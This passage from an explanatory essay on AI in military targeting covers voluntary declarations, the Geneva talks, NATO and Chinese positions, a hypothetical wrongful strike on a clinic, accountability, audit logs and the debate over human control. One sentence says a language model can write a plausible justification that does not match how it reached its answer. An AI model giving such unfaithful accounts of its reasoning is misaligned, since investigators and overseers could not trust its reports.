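
The broadest American-led agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in 2023. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that join promise measures such as testing, training and senior oversight, but the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors. Human Rights Watch objects that the abstract language about "responsibility" in such declarations can obscure states' existing legal duties. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but governments can agree to a voluntary text much sooner than to a treaty, and officials can use it to justify spending on tests.

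Efforts to agree binding rules have centred on Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for years. In a statement to the convention's expert group in September 2026, Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in using force. At the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

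*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the week. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate", and early on Saturday 21 November the conference promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The talks can continue, but either country can veto binding rules again. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, though it would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.

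Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Maven, because a person approves its strikes. A separate UN process deals with military AI more broadly. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) notes that governments, companies and campaigners held informal exchanges on it in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Human Rights Watch called there for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states agree on safeguards.

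The principles for responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021 include traceability, so that people can review how a system reached its output, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Members still apply their own laws and targeting rules. They are also trying to speed up targeting. At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tried out a targeting system called ASGARD. Officials said it cut the time from detection to attack from hours or days to minutes. According to Human Rights Watch, a person reportedly has to approve its attacks, but officials have not ruled out more autonomy later.

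China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons but has defined those weapons narrowly. A paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022 listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started, so a weapon with a working off switch might escape the ban. China publicly demonstrated a drone swarm called Atlas in March 2026. Like the American directive, China's statements on human control have focused on weapons and contain little about the software that recommends targets.

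### Responsibility for one wrong strike

Suppose an air force bombs a building that its database lists as a command post but that became a clinic three years ago. A language model's summary cites two reports in support of the listing, both copied from the same old record. An analyst approves the file in 40 seconds, a commander signs a list of 300 targets, and 12 patients die. This hypothetical case combines errors from real cases and experiments.

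| Who | Possible fault | Evidence of it | Where proof can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold software that counts one source as two | Test results and lists of known faults | The company treats them as trade secrets |
| Data owner | Never rechecked the building | The record's edit history | Someone overwrote the old entry |
| Analyst | Approved without checking the sources | A log of which files the analyst opened | An open file does not prove that anyone read it |
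| Commander | Demanded a pace that left no time for checks | Orders, staffing and dismissed warnings | The commander gave the orders by phone |
| State | Failed to take feasible precautions | The strike, and what its agencies knew | The evidence is secret, or no court can hear the case |

The state's responsibility is usually the easiest to establish, because a state answers for its armed forces regardless of which member made the mistake. This responsibility can be grounds for demanding an apology, compensation or reform, but not for imprisoning anyone.

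Criminal guilt is much harder to prove, because a prosecutor has to show that a particular person acted deliberately or recklessly. This is why the UN mission's finding on Minab depended on what officers had done to verify the target. In the clinic case, the people involved made a terrible mistake together, but each may have an honest defence, and perhaps none of them committed a crime. The developer can say that the air force supplied the duplicate reports. The data owner had 10,000 other buildings to check, the analyst saw two apparent sources, and the commander relied on the analyst.

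A commander is in a weaker position if the records show a choice that made the mistake likely, such as dismissing a warning or halving the review time after earlier errors. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing.

Suing the developer is difficult. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a supplier to the American military generally has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how a court would apply this defence to a learned model, because nobody specifies its exact behaviour. The supplier's warnings would matter either way, so there is good reason to keep a record of them.

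Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would designate in advance an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security. This would stop officials from blaming the software or one another. But naming an analyst who has 40 seconds and cannot see the original reports would be unfair and would leave the cause of the error in place. The accountable person should be someone who can delay the strike, demand another source and add reviewers, usually a commander.

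### The records an investigator needs

An investigator has to reconstruct what people could see when they approved the strike. That requires the versions of the target record, images, no-strike list and software in use at that moment, because staff may have since corrected the database and developers may have retrained the classifier. The system should also save exactly what it displayed, including rankings, confidence scores and warnings. Running a language model again may not reproduce what it displayed, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

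The log should show when the reviewer opened the file, which sources they opened, how long they spent, which alerts they dismissed and any earlier rejections of the same target. The reviewer should record the reason for approval in a sentence identifying the evidence, such as "missile crates visible in this morning's image". The investigator also needs the commander's instructions, including the number of targets requested, the deadline and the number of reviewers on duty. Without these, an inquiry will tend to blame the last person who approved the target.

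Rosen and Anderson-Samways want forces to keep the model's written reasoning too. That reasoning may offer useful leads, but the inputs, outputs and human actions are better evidence because a model can write a plausible justification that does not match how it arrived at its answer.

The log would be fairly easy to store. At the peak of the Iran campaign, Maven's users consumed 20 billion tokens a day. At about four characters per token, that is some 80 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a phone. Images take much more space, but the system can store each one once and record which version the reviewer saw. Getting people to trust the log is harder. Nobody in the targeting unit should be able to edit it, and an office outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

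Even good records can be useless if they are kept secret. An article in Just Security describes a strike on a civilian car after which officials withheld the investigation report because it was classified. Some details, such as an informant's identity, need protection. Common Dreams reports that after Minab, lawmakers asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon could answer both questions without revealing a source, and it could also publish the age of the record and the length of the review. Investigators with security clearance could check those answers against the full log.

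Hudson goes further and proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave harm would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent team had reviewed the data and the approval process, and the public would receive an explanation. The rule would have to define its trigger carefully, because if one strike in 1,000 caused grave harm, a force hitting 400 targets a day would trigger it every two or three days. Staff might also switch to a worse method during the suspension. Suspending only the part that may have failed, such as all target records of the same age, would address the danger and keep the rest of the system working.

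### Stricter control, better testing or fewer restrictions

Human Rights Watch, like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, wants stricter human control because the law relies on human judgement and because a person can notice things that designers did not foresee. Their argument is strongest when the reviewer has independent evidence and enough time, and weaker when a rule only adds signatures. In the clinic case, a third officer reading the same summary would probably have approved the strike too.

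Another approach is to require proof that the system performs well and rely less on approving each output. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow the Pentagon to waive its limits on autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system made no more errors than trained operators. That standard is clear and hard to meet through routine approval. Maven would have failed it in the early tests that Just Security cites, in which it recognised tanks less often than human analysts did. But a classifier could recognise vehicles better than every analyst and still not prevent the strike on the clinic, where the error was in the database. Tests would also have to cover the records and the reviewers. Human Rights Watch adds that tests reveal only some of the ways an AI system may fail, and that forces should not use real battles to find the rest.

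Pentagon officials emphasise the drawbacks of restrictions. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators in April that the United States has "to stay ahead". Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that Maven's engineers studied how people decide under pressure so they could build tools to "amplify human judgment". The retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

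These arguments are serious, and close to decisive for missile defence, because a crew that waits for signed approval may be killed before receiving it. They are much weaker when the target is a building that has stood for ten years. In that case, speed mostly lets a force strike more buildings sooner, and the officials have not shown that a half-hour check would lose a war.

In a war with China, commanders would still have days when they could not spend half an hour on every target. Congress or the Pentagon could list in peacetime which checks a commander may skip under attack, for which kinds of target and for how long. The commander would have to log each use of the exception, and the exception would expire after a day unless a more senior officer renewed it.
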